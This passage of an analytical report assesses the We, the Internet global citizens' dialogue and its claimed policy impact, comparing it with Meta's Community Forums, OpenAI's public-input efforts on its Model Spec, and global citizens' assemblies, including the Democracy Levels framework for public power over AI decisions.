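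Access to officials also varied widely. When Vergne presented the results again at the 2021 IGF in Poland, he counted seven people in the room, and technical problems kept others from joining online. The first guest he asked for a reaction talked at length about a new network architecture instead. One small but practical result was that a member of a Finnish digital rights group asked whether he could reuse the dialogue's videos.

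The agency also suggests that the 2018 pilots changed the IGF's agenda. Participants in the pilots raised the environment, and the IGF made it an official topic in 2020. The timing fits, but many other people were also worried about the climate by then, and the project page gives no evidence that the IGF's planners were responding to the pilots.

### Rwanda, Pakistan and Namibia

A dialogue has changed policy only if the government would otherwise have acted differently. Organisers can present results to officials who never read them, and a government can cite a dialogue but ignore its advice, or adopt a recommendation it already planned to follow. In its 2023 note, Missions Publiques groups very different achievements under one heading, "success stories of impact".

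In Pakistan, the minister responsible for technology attended a debate with 200 citizens and expressed support for large-scale participation. In Namibia, the minister for information and communication technologies attended and publicly promised to consider the results. Both accounts are plausible, but the agency doesn't say what either minister did next. Citizens can hold the Namibian minister to a public promise, but the minister could keep this one without changing anything.

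Missions Publiques makes much stronger claims about Rwanda, writing that its partnership there contributed to a National Startup Act and played "a pivotal role" in shaping the national AI policy. The note doesn't identify any provision that came from the dialogue or any official who credits it. It also cites no Rwandan government document, and none has been found that supports the claims.

The dialogue itself is also very unlikely to have produced a detailed national policy, because AI was not among the subjects of the 2019 workshop in Rwanda, and participants worldwide felt unprepared to discuss it in October 2020. The agency refers to its "partnership" in Rwanda, so the national partner may have advised the government directly, using contacts or experience from the project. If so, the influence could be real, but it would be that of an organisation with access to ministers rather than of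 the citizens who took part.

### The second round

Missions Publiques has announced several successors to the 2020 dialogue. Participedia describes a plan for 2022 to 2025 that included a global citizens' assembly on the future of the internet and a dialogue on the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles that UN members were preparing to negotiate. In March 2022, Tazi and colleagues repeated the promise of a global dialogue. By 2023 the subject had become AI and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds).

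Under the timetable in the 2023 note, pilots in five countries would take place in October 2023, followed by dialogues in about 70 countries in June 2024 and a year of work to bring the results to policymakers. The agency was still inviting strategic partners to help with fundraising, so it probably did not yet have the money. No report, participant count or results from the pilots or the main round have appeared, nor have results from any further We, the Internet dialogue on AI in 2025 or 2026. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, still listed We, the Internet as active in March 2026 but named no event. The main round may have taken place on a smaller scale or under another name, but on the available evidence the 2020 dialogue remains the project's only full-scale one.

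Missions Publiques did find related work, helping the European Commission design and run a citizens' panel on virtual worlds in 2023. Participants tried immersive technology before making recommendations. The Commission had commissioned the panel and planned to publish a policy paper on the subject in June 2023, so the recommendations had a specific audience and a deadline. In its note, the agency wrote that the 2020 experience also showed the need for a regular process and "robust connections with other policy arenas".

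## How it compares with Meta's forums, OpenAI's grants and global assemblies

No government or company had to respond to what participants in the October dialogue said. Companies have often run later dialogues on AI themselves, which lets them act on the results straight away but also lets them choose what people discuss.

Meta has run Community Forums since 2022. The best documented one took place over a weekend in October 2023 and asked participants how AI chatbots should behave towards their users. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the design, and Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report the results on the university's behalf in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*.

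In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to test methods of public participation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later survey of about 1,000 people, which the company used to revise its rules for how its models behave.

Global citizens' assemblies bring a small group of people from many countries into one discussion. The first met in 2021 around the COP26 climate summit, according to *A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly* (2024) by Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by Connected by Data's Tim Davies, describes a successor linked to COP30, the 2025 summit in Brazil.

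| | We, the Internet, October 2020 | Meta forum, October 2023 | OpenAI survey, 2025 | Global Citizens' Assembly, COP30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Networks, social media, street recruiters and some random invitations | Opt-in polling panels, with weighted results | People who could read English | Lottery |
| Sample | About 5,500 in some 70 countries | 1,545 in four countries | About 1,000 in 19 countries | 100 |
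| Control group | None | 1,108 people | Not applicable: people answered once | Not applicable: members wrote recommendations |
| Time | About a day | A weekend | 5 to 20 prompts each | More than 40 hours of learning |
| Information | Written briefing and short videos | Arguments for and against each proposal, and expert panels | Four sample answers to each prompt | Expert input |
| Convenor and funder | Missions Publiques, with support from its Advisory Board | Meta, with Stanford as a partner | OpenAI | Global Citizens' Assembly, in collaboration with Brazil's government |
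| Who could act on the results | Governments and UN bodies, none of which had to respond | Meta | OpenAI | Governments at COP30 |
| Documented effect | No policy change traced to the citizens' results | Chatbot notices, memory and default style, according to Meta | Some changes to the rules, according to OpenAI | Policy recommendations |

### What Meta's control group adds

The polling company YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in joining a discussion. Nearly 4,000 of them were invited, and 1,545 took part. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same surveys before and after the event.

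YouGov recruited the four samples separately, and Chang and colleagues treat the forum as four deliberations. This avoids the lopsided global averages of We, the Internet. But they go too far when they say the results apply to each country's general population. YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, and most of those interviewed did not want to join the forum. Weighting the answers by age, gender and education cannot correct for an unusual interest in AI. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Even so, these samples are much better suited to estimating opinion than the October dialogue's.

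One question was whether chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service without telling them. On a scale from 0 to 10, American participants' average support fell from 5.11 to 4.15. Support also fell in the American control group, which did not deliberate, from 5.14 to 4.77, perhaps because the survey itself made people think about the subject. That fall was more than a third as large as the participants', and without a control group Stanford might have credited the whole drop to the forum. In Germany the control group's fall was about half as large as the participants', and the difference was too small to rule out chance.

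Chang and colleagues compared changes in participants' opinions with changes in a control group's on 36 proposals. The difference was statistically significant on 11 proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about two such results per country at the usual 5% threshold, so the American discussions seem to have changed opinions rather little.

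If a weekend of discussion changes few answers, a good poll would have produced many of the same ones for less money, which is awkward for Vergne's argument that policymakers need informed opinions instead of ordinary polls. Chang and colleagues reply that an opinion that survives hearing the counterarguments is worth more than one that nobody has challenged. That seems right, but it concerns the legitimacy of the answers, since a poll's numbers would look much the same.

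The control group has its own weaknesses. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people who fill in a form. In Germany, the two groups' views already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, though most of the gaps were small.

Stanford also prepared its materials more carefully. An advisory committee vetted the briefing, and each proposal came with arguments for and against it, whereas the American slides for We, the Internet listed AI recommendations without their drawbacks. At Stanford's events, software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet participants, making it harder for a couple of confident people to dominate.

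Participants became more favourable to AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and by between four and five percentage points in each of the other three countries. The comparison with the control group covers the chatbot proposals but not this question, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the forum. Meta had an obvious interest in this result, and an independent test of the materials would be useful. The Behavioural Insights Team calls such processes promising, but the consultancy was Meta's partner in designing and running the forum.

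### What Meta did with the results

Meta can change its products without persuading anyone else, and it links several decisions to the forums. According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the results guided the company's approach to chatbot memory and the notices that tell people about AI features. They also helped a team choose a more neutral default style for its AI agents.

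The most specific example is Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual worlds. It had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries, making it larger than the October dialogue. Meta credits the forum with a direct role in adding "mute assist", a tool based on automatic speech detection, to its virtual-reality platform Horizon.

This is Meta's own account, and outsiders can't tell what the company would have done without the forums. It is still more specific than Missions Publiques' claims about Rwanda.

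Meta is less careful in describing what participants wanted. It reports an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as people know about it. In the Stanford results, 74% to 84% supported this, depending on the country, which is a large majority, but a noticeable minority did not support it. A version that also let people see and delete their chat history had more support in all four countries, at 78% to 88%. Meta mentions user controls elsewhere on the page, but its example of consensus is the version that gives users less control.

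Product decisions are harder to find for the later forums. In October 2024, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed how personal and human-like AI agents should be. Afterwards, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* set out three sensible commitments: Meta would publish more about how it used the results, the lab would call participants back to explain the company's response, and independent researchers would evaluate the data. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, lists findings and no decision that followed from them.

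In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, took part in the forum. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* again names no product decision, though only four months had passed since the forum. In November 2025 Meta also held a forum on wearable devices, with 550 people from the same two countries. Meta reports that one question was who should decide the rules for the technology, which goes well beyond product design.

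With six companies involved, no single one can easily tailor the questions to its own product. But they all have an interest in selling AI agents, so this protection has the same limit as the mixed membership of We, the Internet's Advisory Board. Backers also saw their own views in the results, as the Swiss government and Facebook had in 2020. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, an executive from the AI company Cohere says the discussions "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". The lab planned another industry-wide forum, with more companies, for 2026.

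### OpenAI's grants and the survey that followed

In 2023, OpenAI funded ten separate experiments rather than one global deliberation. Its nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 to test how the public could decide what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law" (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners tried quite different approaches, including video discussions, public audits of AI models and mathematical methods for choosing a small set of statements to represent a large group. They did not share a sample or questionnaire, so the programme's results cannot show what the world thinks about AI.

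OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports several lessons about method that apply to We, the Internet. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor access to technology. A team in the Philippines found that speech recognition tools struggled with the main local languages, which made discussions there harder to transcribe. These problems make Missions Publiques' use of local partners, some of whom recruited in the street, look better, even though it produced uneven samples.

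Many teams also found that opinions changed frequently, sometimes from day to day. OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to bring out more stable values and sensitive or frequent enough to catch real changes. The October dialogue took place only once, and if opinions on AI generally change this often, its single end-of-day survey is a weak basis for policy.

Two of the teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. This is another reason to be cautious about the finding that 87% of We, the Internet participants wanted more citizens' dialogues, since taking part may have created some of that support.

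After the grants, OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. In August 2025, OpenAI reported on the team's work on the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choice. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time.

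If OpenAI counted how often the two rankings put a pair of answers in the same order, random rankings would agree half the time, which would make 80% agreement less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training used data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

Participants in OpenAI's exercise worked alone and did not hear one another's arguments, so it was a survey rather than a deliberation. OpenAI admits that participants judged answers without weighing one principle against another. The lack of discussion was a step back from We, the Internet, where people at least talked to each other. But OpenAI's exercise was much more closely tied to a decision. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and staff adopted some, deferred others and rejected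 the rest. They did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes since the first version. It groups feedback forms and published criticism with "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", so it is impossible to tell how much came from the democratic inputs. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

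### One assembly or many dialogues

We, the Internet has more in common with an option that Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) calls "distributed dialogue". A network of partners holds local discussions within a common framework, a global report combines the findings, and the partners also push for change locally. Another option is a global assembly, in which a lottery selects one core group from many countries and communities organise their own assemblies alongside it.

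A single assembly gives its members more time and requires people from different countries to argue with each other. In the October dialogue, each country held its own discussion, so American participants never had to answer the Brazilian groups' point about access, for example. This is a real drawback for decisions that 72% of participants wanted made at the global level.

An assembly of 100 people is too small to include someone from every country, and a lottery weighted by population would usually leave out a country as small as Rwanda. Distributed dialogues reach more places and can use more languages. They also leave countries with local organisations that know the subject, which may be worth more to a national government than an average of world opinion. Combining the two, as in Connected by Data's global assembly, seems better than choosing between them, provided that the local groups'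 findings reach the core assembly.

Neither design matters much for policy unless it is linked to a body that can act on the results. Advocates call this link "docking". Davies gives a UK example in which the Department for Education commissioned a distributed dialogue on AI in schools. Teachers ran classroom discussions from a toolkit, more than 1,000 students contributed over six weeks, and the department changed its standards for generative AI. Connected by Data worked on that project and is judging its own work, but the department had asked the question and controlled the standards. No government had that role in the October dialogue.

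Davies also cites We, the Internet as proof that distributed dialogue can inform technology policy, but the evidence for this is weak. The project's most convincing influence, on the German–Emirati options paper, came from the June stakeholder dialogue, not the distributed dialogue with the public.

The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in July 2026, is an obvious forum for public deliberation to connect to. In his submission beforehand, Davies accepted that the agenda was already out and made modest requests for the first meeting: exhibition space for existing public dialogues, places on the speaking list for their representatives, and live links so that citizens elsewhere could question experts. He left a formal connection to a transnational assembly for later meetings.

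A white paper was published on 6 July to coincide with the opening, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). Davies's summary of it in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* still called on leaders to create docking points where they would "hear, consider and engage with" evidence from public deliberations. Davies also reports that the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, a group of UN agencies, governments, civil society organisations and academics that began at the Paris AI summit, is planning a citizens' dialogue on AI in more than 100 countries. It would use deliberative polling, which could provide the before-and-after measurements that We, the Internet lacked.

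### Good deliberation and real power

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to separate how well people deliberate from how much power they have. Their Democracy Levels framework has six levels. Take a company's rules on whether its AI may try to persuade people:

- At level 0, the company writes the rules alone.
- At level 1, it asks the public for recommendations and interprets them as it likes.
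- At level 2, the public process produces actual rules, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure that it set in advance.
- At level 3, the company has no veto.
- At level 4, binding processes also start automatically in certain conditions, such as a plan to deploy a new model.
- At level 5, the public system decides when and how to hold such processes too.

Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately, asking, among other things, whether participants represent the population, understand the issue and produce decisions that someone could carry out. They warn against giving more power to a process that does these things badly, because that would make bad decisions binding.

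They put Meta's Community Forums at level 1. OpenAI's survey also belongs there because staff decided which proposals to adopt. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, but it was not designed to represent the public. The October dialogue is harder to place because level 1 assumes that an authority asked for advice, and none did. Its power was therefore level 1 at best, and its recruitment and measurement were weaker than those of Meta's forum. However, it reached many more countries than the 2023 forum, and its convenor did not sell the technology under discussion.

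One objection to the company projects is that they start too late. By the time participants discuss how a chatbot should behave, the company has already decided to build it. None of the 36 proposals that Chang and colleagues compared addressed whether Meta should put chatbots in its apps. OpenAI asked people to rank answers from its models, and it says that the more authority a rule has, the less likely changes to it are to succeed. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024), which compares projects by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, begins with the purpose of each. That is a good place to begin, because a company that wants advice on a feature would design a very different event from one that wants to share control of its technology.

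Meta responds that it asked about basic values in 2023 so that it could apply the results to many later products. OpenAI says that a model's default behaviour is powerful in itself, and that more consequential changes would need further deliberation and expert advice. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, add that companies know their systems better than governments do and can act faster than regulators.

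These are decent reasons for consulting people about a chatbot's behaviour, which affects everyone who uses it, but they don't explain why the earlier decisions should stay closed to the public. Ovadya and colleagues list the safety thresholds a model must meet before release among the decisions that might suit a democratic process. A company could reach level 2 by asking a forum like Meta's what those thresholds should be and committing beforehand to the grounds on which it would overrule the answer.
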